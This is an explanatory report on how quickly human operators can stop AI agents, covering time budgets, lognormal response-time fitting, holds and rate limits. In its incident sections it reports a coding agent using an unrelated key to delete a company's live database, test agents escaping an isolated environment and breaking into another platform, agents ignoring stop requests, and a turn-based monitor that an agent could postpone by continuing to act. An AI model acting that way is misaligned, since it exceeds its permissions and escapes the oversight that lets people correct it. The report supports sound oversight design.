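# Human Response Time in AI Oversight and the Minimum Requirements for an Operator's Safety Interface

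## What has to happen between a warning and a stop

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. This has become more important with AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks over many steps and use tools to send messages, change files and move money. An agent's mistake can have effects within minutes or seconds. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but a stop button is of little use if the operator reaches it after the damage has happened.

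*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when their judgment, preset criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has picked these people, trained them and given them the job. A system's operator is a person who has this job and can stop, pause or correct the system.

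Successful stops seem to be uncommon. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 retained for analysis. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a collection of harms leaves out cases where someone stepped in and no harm followed. Where a stop was possible but absent and the system was an agent, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop it. A faster operator would not have helped in those cases, because speed matters only once a working stop exists and someone has the authority to use it.

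### The sequence, in an invented refund shop

In a hypothetical online shop, AI agents issue refunds, and a separate monitoring program checks them in batches and flags suspicious batches. An operator sees each alert on a screen and can keep the money in the shop's account by halting payouts before they become irreversible. The median time from alert to irreversible payout is 180 seconds, and the operator's median response time is 60 seconds.

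Eight things have to happen, in order, before a bad batch stops.

| Step | In the refund shop |
|---|---|
| The harmful act begins | An agent approves thirty refunds for goods that nobody returned |
| A monitor detects it | The monitor finds that the thirty accounts share one address |
| An alert reaches the operator | A message appears on the screen, with a sound |
| The operator notices | The operator looks up from other work |
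| The operator understands | The operator opens the batch and sees the shared address |
| The operator decides | The operator judges that a halt is worth the delay to honest customers |
| The operator acts | The operator presses the halt control |
| The action takes effect | The payment system stops sending money |

Researchers who have studied the problem divide the operator's work into much the same four steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists detection, understanding, decision-making and action execution in its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), a method for estimating how often people fail at safety tasks. It adds coordination between teams when more than one has to respond. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, after which the overseer returns to monitoring to see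 what the intervention did.

The steps before and after the operator's response are easier to forget. A slow monitor uses up time that the operator can't recover, and in some cases there was never enough time to intervene. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) examines accidents with automated vehicles. In seven of the ten rear-end crashes with usable data, intervention was not possible because the hazard appeared too late or the car was going too fast to stop. In the other three, the driver could have prevented the collision by braking harder.

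An activity can continue after the operator presses the stop control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis, examines an AI system that monitors chat messages for threats. After someone decides to change what the system looks for, technical steps (testing, deployment cycles) and organisational ones (approvals) can significantly delay the change, and threats go undetected in the meantime. The refund shop could face similar delays if its halt control only filed a request that a payments manager had to confirm. A halt may also cover less than the operator thinks. Perez points out that with agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In the shop, payouts might stop while another agent kept issuing store credit.

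Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It also gives whoever controls the agent's working environment the duty to revert its effects where necessary, as well as halt it. Some actions stay easy to reverse for longer than others. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building rules into the software that runs agents, uses the term reversibility window for the period in which someone can still undo an action without added cost. If a human would take longer than that to answer, asking one is too slow. In the shop, the window for a refund closes when the money leaves, and recovering it afterwards means writing to thirty strangers who may not return it.

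### Time available and time required

Two stretches of time decide whether the operator succeeds, and both start at the alert.

The *time available* runs from the alert to the point where stopping no longer prevents the harm. Driving researchers call it the time budget. The reversibility window opens when the act occurs, so the time available is shorter than that window whenever the monitor takes time to detect the act. In the shop, the median time available is 180 seconds.

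The *time required* runs from the alert until the operator's action has taken effect. It includes any wait for a busy operator and any lag in the machinery after the operator acts. The *response time* is the part the operator spends noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. The shop's 60 seconds is a response time, so the time required is longer if the alert has to queue or the payment system is slow to respond.

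These definitions need care when figures come from other fields, which measure these times differently. Sherry and Bashatah include the machine's own response, such as braking time, in response time, so their figure is close to the time required as defined here. They also start counting when intervention becomes necessary, whether or not an alert has sounded. The NRC shortens the time available by the whole delay until operators have acknowledged the cue. If an alarm rings for a minute before anyone acknowledges it, the NRC's convention takes that minute off the time available, whereas a clock that starts at the alert adds it to the response time. Either convention works, but a designer who takes the time available from one source and the response time from another can count that minute twice or omit it.

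The *late probability* is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) defines the nuclear version almost identically, as the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than is available before undesired consequences occur. Sherry and Bashatah estimate the late probability by dividing the number of runs in which the operator finished too late by the total number of runs.

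A *non-response* occurs when an operator never reacts to an alert, as distinct from reacting slowly. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Nobody had assigned the riders to watch the escalator, so the case is weak evidence of how often a trained operator would fail to respond. But it does show that people can fail to act even when the hazard is visible and they are free to press a working stop button, and giving those riders a few more minutes might have changed nothing.

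Non-responses also tend to drop out of the data. Of the 48 accidents that Sherry and Bashatah collected, 13 yielded no usable timing, in some cases because the operator never acted. An average over the remaining cases describes only the people who responded, so an accurate estimate has to count non-responses separately.

An operator can also respond promptly but make the wrong decision, for example by attributing the thirty refunds to a product recall and letting them through. The NRC's method estimates the probability of failing despite having enough time separately from the probability of running out of time.

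### In the loop and on the loop

Whether a slow operator causes harm depends on what the system does while it waits. With a *human in the loop*, the system does nothing until the person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and the person can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They place the dividing line between two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves; at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same batch and the same two buttons, but if the operator is away, the payout is blocked in the first case and goes through in the second.

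The refund shop has its operator on the loop. If the operator were in the loop instead, every batch would wait for a signature, so a slow answer would keep customers waiting but no money would leave by default. This may well solve the problem of lateness for rare and costly actions, but it has two drawbacks. Delaying some actions does harm, and a person who must approve everything may stop looking. Baum and Laux observe that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight. They regard effective oversight as an on-the-loop role, which requires the person to be prepared and in a position to intervene. Sherry and Bashatah see operators of aircraft and other largely automated systems also moving from commanding the automation to supervising it, while the standards for testing such systems still date from when the operator was in the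 loop.

### Live oversight and later review

Oversight also differs in when the person looks. In live oversight, the operator can intervene before the output takes effect. In later review, someone reads logs or samples of past work, and what they find can change only what the system does next. The distinction depends on whether the output has already taken effect, not on the length of the delay. Reading a log ten seconds after a payment goes through is later review, while Baum and Laux count a once-a-day batch check as live, with some latency, provided that nothing in the batch takes effect until the check is over.

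*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of a real case of later review. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used the collected feedback to update the assistant once during the study. By the time a tutor spotted a bad explanation, the student had already read it. Whether the tutor took one minute or ten to notice the error made no difference to that student, so response time in the sense used here hardly applies.

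In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for measures that act beforehand or in real time to prevent failure, and "oversight" largely for detecting and remedying failure afterwards or for setting policy. By their definition, an operator who halts payouts is exercising control. They also note that some systems run too quickly for any human to supervise in real time, such as automated fuel injector pumps, which engineers keep safe by fixing limits in advance. Baum and Laux make a similar point about emergency braking in an automated car, where nobody can step in during the manoeuvre but a person can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage. The shop's equivalent would be a cap on what an agent may refund in an hour. A cap works even when the operator is asleep, but someone has to choose the right limit before knowing what the next fraud will look like.

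### Why an average delay is not enough

If a payout takes 180 seconds, a designer cannot safely assume that the operator will take 60 and halt it with two minutes to spare. Designers in other fields have made similar assumptions. Flight-test guidance in the United States has test pilots wait one second for detection and three for reaction before they respond to certain malfunctions, and Sherry and Bashatah trace the three seconds to a circular of July 1968. Crews at that time watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while pilots on routine flights don't expect one.

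The delay has to be treated as random because the causes of a quick or slow response vary from one alert to the next in ways that nobody can know in advance. For example, the operator may have been reading another alert, or the batch may have looked ordinary at first glance. Sherry and Bashatah stress that even the same operator following the same procedure takes different times in different circumstances, and that the time available varies too. The times can have long tails, meaning that a few cases take far longer than the rest, especially when the automation hands over to the operator. In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn that analysts of nuclear plants usually use a single figure for the time required, such as the mean or the maximum, which can mask the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.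 They recommend using the full range of both the time required and the time available.

Two operators with the same average response time can differ in how many payouts they stop. Suppose one operator answers ten alerts in 60 seconds each, while another answers nine in 40 seconds each and the tenth in 240. Both average 60 seconds. If every payout became irreversible after 180 seconds and halts took effect at once, the first operator would stop all ten batches and the second would lose one. A manager who looked only at typical performance would still prefer the second operator, who is faster on nine alerts out of ten.

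The median has the same weakness. A median response time of 60 seconds means that half of the responses take longer, but it doesn't show whether they take 70 seconds or ten minutes. Similarly, some batches will pay out well before the median of 180 seconds. A halt can therefore come too late even when neither time is unusual. For example, the money is lost if a response takes 100 seconds and the payout becomes final after 90. To find out how often this happens, the shop needs to know how both times vary around their medians and whether slow responses tend to occur on the batches that leave the least time.

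## Estimating how much time there is before harm

The time available differs from one type of action to the next, so a designer has to estimate it for each type separately. An agent that issues refunds and also closes customer accounts needs two estimates. Each takes three steps:

1. Name the harm precisely enough that someone with a clock could say when it happened.
2. Find the last moment at which a stop still prevents that harm, counting from the start of the harmful act.
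3. Subtract the time the monitor takes to detect the act and the time the alert takes to reach the operator.

The remainder is the time available. The time required already includes any lag before a halt takes effect, so the designer does not subtract that lag here.

In the refund shop, the harm is money leaving the account for goods that nobody returned. Suppose the money typically leaves 240 seconds after an agent approves a refund, the monitor checks new refunds every 120 seconds, and alerts reach the screen almost at once. If the agent approves a bad batch just before a check, the operator has nearly 240 seconds to respond. If the agent approves it just after a check, nearly 120 seconds pass before the alert, and the operator has about 120 seconds left. The median is the 180 seconds given earlier.

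The time available can vary greatly depending on which harm is being considered. If the shop also emails each customer a confirmation at the moment of approval, and the harm is a false promise of a refund, the operator has no time to prevent it.

### Why the answer is a range

Even with everything else fixed, the shop's time available can vary by up to two minutes, depending on when the monitor checks. The 240 seconds before the payment company sends the money will vary too. If the company sends it after 150 seconds on a quiet night, the operator has 30 seconds to respond to a batch that has just missed a check.

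A shop with good records can measure this range. For each past or rehearsed case, it needs to know when the act began, when the monitor detected it, when the alert appeared and when the harm became final. In some cases the time between alert and harm will be negative because the alert came after the harm. These cases belong in the data, since leaving them out makes the arrangement look safer than it is. A shop without records can start from a cautious lower bound by subtracting the longest plausible delay before the alert from the shortest plausible time to harm (here 150 minus 120, or 30 seconds).

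The time between a warning and harm can vary widely, even for the same car. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which two partly automated cars were driven towards obstacles on a closed track in China. One car gave warnings in five of the tests, between 2.02 and 8.12 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. The average was 3.79 seconds, so a designer who relied on it would have overestimated the shortest warning time by 1.77 seconds. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box, and when a system fails to recognise a hazard, it gives no alert from which to measure the time left.

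### When detection uses up the time

The same researchers drove the cars round bends at up to 120 km/h. The lane-departure warning sounded only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before a car would leave its lane, while Li and colleagues cite 2.72 seconds as an average driver's reaction time to a takeover request. Neither car issued takeover requests, so the researchers treated the warning as one. The lane-keeping function switched off whenever the warning sounded, which left the driver to do all the steering.

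Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering. Designers shouldn't use this figure as a safe minimum, because it is the sum of two times that don't measure how long a driver needs to regain control of the steering. These are the shortest average warning on the bends (0.47 seconds) and the time that drivers had left before a collision in some of the obstacle tests (1.40 seconds).

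Detection can also be slow when the sensors pick up the hazard early. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The timeline below combines Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings with details from *Blind Spot*, another account of the crash.

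| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an imminent collision |
| About 0.2 | The system alerted the safety driver |

Between the first detection and the emergency, the system kept reclassifying the woman and restarted its tracking each time, so it failed to predict her path. It then took another second to alert the driver. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels less than four metres in 0.2 seconds.

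An estimate that started from the first detection would have given the driver 5.6 seconds. An estimate has to count the detection delay until the monitor recognises the danger, and the delivery delay until the person can see or hear the alert. Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video. It also reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber is right, better recognition alone could have recovered most of the lost time.

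### One irreversible call

AI agents do harm at very different speeds. At the fast end, a single command does all of the damage.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it had a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used the key to send one deletion command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder said that Railway's setup required no confirmation.

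An operator could have had at most nine seconds, and only if monitoring and alerting took no time. The operator may have had no time at all, because a provider may carry out a command in full once it has accepted it. An earlier alert would have had to respond to something before the deletion, such as the agent's use of a key from a file unrelated to its task.

Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups separate from those of its users. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident database entry, puts the outage at 30 hours. Customers of the rental companies were arriving to collect cars for which there was no record. The time available to prevent permanent data loss was evidently long, but there were at most nine seconds to prevent disruption to the rental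 companies.

### A runaway process

Other harms grow while the system runs, so even a late stop prevents part of the damage. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Knight had missed one of its eight servers when it installed new trading code. An old program on that server started up and kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count of the shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

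The harm accumulated during trading, so the designer of such a system has to choose an amount of harm and estimate the time until it is reached. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. If the firm could have survived a loss of $50 million, it had about five minutes to stop. This estimate is rough, because the trading was probably uneven and the final loss depended on later prices. Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected, but it had not connected the limit to any automatic control. No person could have enforced it, because Knight's total unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second.

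The starting point was just as uncertain. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes from the first email to prevent the entire loss. But the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed the growing positions on a monitoring tool that produced no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits.

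That tool also ran late when trading was heavy. A burst of activity can speed up the harm and slow down the monitor at the same time, so an estimate that treats the time to harm and the detection delay as independent can be misleading. The shop would have the same problem if its monitor fell behind whenever an agent approved refunds unusually fast. In such a system, the cautious lower bound may be fairly typical of a bad day.

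The staff then shortened the time further. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers start sending unwanted orders too.

### Slow accumulation, and how quickly laboratories notice

At the slow end, harm builds up over hours, days or weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during these tests. It later replayed the recorded activity through its current monitoring system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI* (Diario TI, 2026), a news report on that publication, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than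 30 hours before the break-in.

How much time the security team would have had depends on which event counts as the harm. The alert would have come half an hour after the escape, but more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that OpenAI believes a day would have been enough time to interrupt the agents. A replay is fair evidence of when an alert would have appeared, but it can't show how quickly anyone would have acted on it.

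A second measurement comes from September 2026, when a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the training run was still going when the review began. The delay from the act to the start of human review was therefore up to 18 minutes, 120 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

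Much of this delay depends on when the monitor runs. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed agents' work after a session ended. By October, OpenAI was checking its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs whenever an agent summarised its earlier work and at the end of each turn, which is the stretch of work before an agent hands back control. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the company was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

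Checking at fixed intervals limits the wait for the next check, but checking at the end of each turn does not, because a turn can last as long as the agent keeps working. Diario TI reports that outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found this weakness in the version OpenAI used until 21 July, in which an agent could delay its review indefinitely by continuing to act.

An alert can also arrive when nobody is at work. OpenAI's top-priority alerts generally reach the responsible teams within 15 minutes, but according to Diario TI, only those from its most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. For most other activity, the company sends alerts during working hours. Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, so even a 30-hour window could begin and end over a weekend.

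Some slow harms never produce a moment that looks like an emergency. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers talked it into discounts and free goods until the business went broke. No single discount would have justified an alert. A monitor would have had to track the running total, and the time available to respond would have depended on the alert threshold. An alert at a 10 percent loss leaves far more time than one at 80 percent, but causes more false alarms.

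### Incidents with no usable moment

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure. In one type, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Of the 60 incidents of this type, 54 involved an agent working with high autonomy, meaning it made and acted on decisions itself while the person delegated, approved or observed.

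High-autonomy cases made up only 242 of the 695 incidents, so the contrast is large. Wang and colleagues warn against reading it as a difference in risk, since the databases contain publicly reported incidents, not a sample of everything agents do. The cases are more useful for showing why people have no time to step in before harm occurs. In some, such as PocketOS, the agent acted faster than anyone could react. In others, the system had no step where it paused for a person. At one financial firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by disguising the request as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

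The figure of 60 incidents understates the problem because Wang and colleagues place failures that nobody noticed in time in a separate category, with 152 incidents. An operator who never learns of a failure also has no time to respond. The two figures can't be added because one incident can fall into several categories. A further 42 incidents involve failed attempts to intervene, including cases where agents carried on after a user told them to stop.

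### Making the window longer

If the time available is too short, the designer can speed up detection or push back the point of no return. The second lengthens what Besanson calls the reversibility window. Wang and colleagues argue that an interface can't add reversibility afterwards, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. In one of their cases, an agent from Google was clearing a project's cache when it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. If the deleted files had gone to the recycle bin, the user would have had days to notice.

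*Staging* means the agent works on a copy or a draft, and a separate step makes the result live. The operator has until that step to intervene. Staging protects the live system only if the agent has no other way into it. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could access a key that worked on the live system.

*Holding* means that the system accepts an action but waits before carrying it out. In the refund shop, a longer hold gains more time than faster checks do:

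| Arrangement | Shortest time available | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves after 240 seconds, checks every 120 | 120 seconds | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Same hold, checks every 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 210 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Money leaves after 600 seconds, checks every 120 | 480 seconds | 540 seconds | 600 seconds |

Faster checks cannot give the operator more than the original 240 seconds. Extending the hold to ten minutes can, but it makes every honest customer wait six minutes longer. That delay seems minor for refunds, but for an agent that responds to a cyberattack, a ten-minute hold could do more damage than the mistakes it prevents.

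*Rate-limiting* caps how much an agent can do in a given period. It doesn't delay the first harmful act, but it slows the growth of total harm. The damage before a stop is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time from the first bad act until the stop takes effect. Suppose the shop paid refunds immediately, each refund was worth $50, and the shop could tolerate a loss of $1,000, or 20 refunds. If detection and halting took five minutes in a slow case, the cap could be no higher than four refunds a minute.

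US regulators already required Knight to have a similar safeguard, with controls that stop a broker from entering orders beyond preset capital limits. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic control of this kind for the firm as a whole. A cap would not have helped PocketOS, where a single command caused the harm.

These protections can also weaken over time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "practical drift", in which people gradually depart from written procedure as they make their work more efficient. A manager at the shop might cut the hold from 240 seconds to 120 because customers complain about slow refunds. If checks still ran every 120 seconds, a batch that just missed one would pay out as the alert appeared.

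## How long people take to respond

Most measurements of how quickly people respond to an automated system come from partly automated cars. When such a car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers and reports average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the study and its conditions. The average of these averages is 2.72 seconds.

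These figures come from Zhang et al. (2019), who collected 520 averages from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each average describes a group of drivers under one set of conditions, so the range reflects differences between conditions and leaves out variation among drivers in the same group. In the slowest group, which averaged 19.79 seconds, some drivers almost certainly took longer.

Takeovers look faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably watching the road, whereas many participants in simulator studies were reading or watching a video.

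Drivers who are under no pressure take much longer. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control without an emergency, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said that designers have to accommodate this full range, not just the mean or median.

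Takeover times are typically right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers averaged 2.65 seconds, and that the time budgets researchers suggested exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6.00 seconds.

### When to stop the clock

The measured response time depends on which action counts as the response. The international standard measures takeover time from the request to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands are ready, for example when they return to the wheel or press a button. Others measure until the driver has conscious control, which usually means turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Liang and colleagues use the later point, partly because getting the hands ready is more of a reflex and the time it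 takes changes little between situations.

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, measured both how long drivers took to press a takeover button and how long they then took to start controlling the car. Thirty drivers watched videos in a simulator and completed 540 takeovers in total. They pressed the button an average of 3.12 seconds after the request, with a range of 1.95 to 5.55 seconds. They took another 3.89 seconds on average to start controlling the car, with a range of 0.05 to 21.20 seconds. Measuring only the button press would have missed more than half of the average delay and nearly all of the variation.

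Drivers take even longer to regain stable control. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found that drivers' speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle after a takeover. They also cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control. The average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

Response time at the refund shop can also be measured to different end points. Its operator might acknowledge an alert after five seconds, press the halt control after 60 seconds, and need several more minutes to work out which other batches are affected. The response time that matters for stopping the payout is 60 seconds, but if the shop's software logs only acknowledgements, it will record five.

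### Responses that take minutes

*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) reports how operators of a partly autonomous workboat responded to its recommendations during five days of trials. The mean response time was 4.83 seconds, the median was 4.85, and the range was 2.6 to 7.4. The operators accepted 14 of the 16 recommendations and overrode the other two.

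These times show no long tail, but the log covers only 16 events and two operators. If one response in 20 were very slow, there would still be a 44 percent chance of seeing none in 16 independent events. Kondratyev and colleagues say that their log is not a general model of human response.

Response times in nuclear control rooms are longer and more varied. For *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (1987), Weston, Whitehead and Graves timed twelve crews from the LaSalle nuclear plant during eight simulated accidents. They started the clock at a clear signal that something was wrong and stopped it when the crew began the correct action. They sorted the actions into ten groups and fitted a lognormal distribution to the times in each. The table shows seven of the groups, with 95th percentiles calculated from the fitted curves.

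| Action | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Back up an automatic reactor shutdown by hand | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Call for last-resort systems that pump dirty water into the reactor | 1.4 minutes | About an hour |
| Operate a system by hand before it starts automatically | 1.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Operate a system by hand after it fails to start automatically | 2.3 minutes | 13 minutes |
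| Override an automatic system that would make things worse | 3.8 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Override a false signal that nothing directly shows to be false | 10.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Restore electricity supplied from outside the plant | 11.2 minutes | 59 minutes |

The same kind of crew, in the same room, took about 90 times as long to override a false signal as to back up a shutdown. Backing up a shutdown is a standard response to an unmistakable event, whereas overriding a false signal requires the crew to work out that an instrument is wrong when no other instrument shows the error. The false-signal figure is rough because it comes from a single action in one drill, but that imprecision is far too small to explain the gap.

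On-call software engineers might be an even closer match for people who oversee AI agents, since they leave other work, or their beds, to investigate an unfamiliar fault. Comparable published measurements of their response times are hard to find. In September 2026, someone at OpenAI began to review an alert after three minutes, but this is a single case and covers only the time until the review began. A company with an on-call rota could get better figures from its own paging records.

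### Why the lognormal fits

A lognormal distribution often describes response times well. Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik (2014), in *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers*, note that nearly every study of reaction times has found a right skew, and that several have found that a lognormal distribution fits well. Zhang et al. also found that a lognormal distribution fitted their data better than a normal one, though they used group averages, not individual responses.

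One explanation for the lognormal shape is that the causes of delay tend to multiply. If an unfamiliar batch takes twice as long to read, and a tired operator takes one and a half times as long as usual, a tired operator might take three times as long to read an unfamiliar batch. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and the sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of the response time would then follow a bell curve, which is the definition of a lognormal distribution. This would also explain why Zhang et al. found a correlation of 0.82 between a group's average response time and the spread of its times.

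Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) recorded 252 takeovers by 21 people for *ViE-Take*, a study of how emotions affect takeovers, and found that reaction times followed a normal distribution rather than a lognormal one. However, they measured the time until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, button presses were the quick and consistent part of the response, and the standard deviation of their times was only a fifth of the mean. A lognormal that narrow looks almost symmetrical, so the two findings are compatible. A normal distribution may be good enough for the time someone takes to acknowledge an alert, but it is a poor choice for the time they need to read and judge a batch.

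The curve also depends on whose responses it describes. Rakhshan and colleagues distinguish the distribution for a population of drivers from the distribution for one driver, and propose warning systems that learn the individual driver's distribution. If the shop pools the times of its three operators, the curve describes an alert that any of them might receive, and it will be too optimistic for every alert on the slowest operator's shift.

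### Fitting the curve from two numbers

A lognormal has two parameters. The first, μ, is the natural logarithm of the median. The second, σ, measures the spread. A designer can calculate both from the median and the 95th percentile, which is the time within which 95 percent of responses finish:

- μ = ln(median)
- σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645

The number 1.645 appears because 95 percent of a bell curve lies below 1.645 standard deviations above its middle.

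Suppose the shop's recorded response times have a median of 60 seconds and a 95th percentile of 180 seconds. Then μ is ln(60), or 4.09, and σ is ln(3) ÷ 1.645, or 0.67. The designer can find any other percentile by multiplying the median by *e* raised to the power *z*σ, where *z* is the standard normal value for that percentile.

| Share of responses finished | *z* | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 60 seconds |
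| 75 percent | 0.674 | 94 seconds |
| 90 percent | 1.282 | 141 seconds |
| 95 percent | 1.645 | 180 seconds |
| 99 percent | 2.326 | 284 seconds |

The mean is 75 seconds, a quarter more than the median, because the slow responses pull it up. The table can be checked against the shop's records, which should show 90 percent of responses finishing within 141 seconds. If they show a different figure, either the lognormal is the wrong shape or someone has miscalculated the 95th percentile. A figure of 200 seconds would mean the 95th percentile is miscalculated, because the 90th percentile can't be higher than the 95th. A normal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile would not fit, because it would put a fifth of the responses before the alert.

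Some authors report the spread of response times using base-10 logarithms, so a designer has to multiply their figures by 2.303 to get σ in the formula above. For example, Weston and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.46 for operating a system that failed to start automatically, which converts to a σ of 1.06. Using 0.46 directly would put the 95th percentile at about 5 minutes instead of 13.

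When a source reports the mean and the median but no percentiles, their ratio also gives σ, which equals the square root of 2 ln(mean ÷ median). Zhang et al. found that the mean takeover time was typically 1.123 times the median, which implies a σ of about 0.48. The slowest 5 percent of drivers would then take at least 2.2 times as long as the median driver.

The far end of the response-time curve is always uncertain. In one example, Weston and colleagues estimated a 0.0014 chance that a crew would still not have worked out what to do after 55 minutes. Because the estimate rested on 18 observations, its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.00004 to 0.047, a more than thousandfold range.

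Expert ratings are a poor substitute for measuring response times. Weston and colleagues originally planned to predict response times from operators' and instructors' ratings of difficulty. But the ratings were only weakly linked to the time crews took to recognise a problem, and not linked to the time they took to decide what to do. Raters often gave scores that spanned almost the whole scale, even though they had just finished the drill.

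### What makes responses slower or less predictable

Some conditions slow every response by a similar proportion, others slow only some responses, and many do both. A proportional slowdown raises the median without changing σ, while slowing only some responses widens the spread and can delay the slowest responses more.

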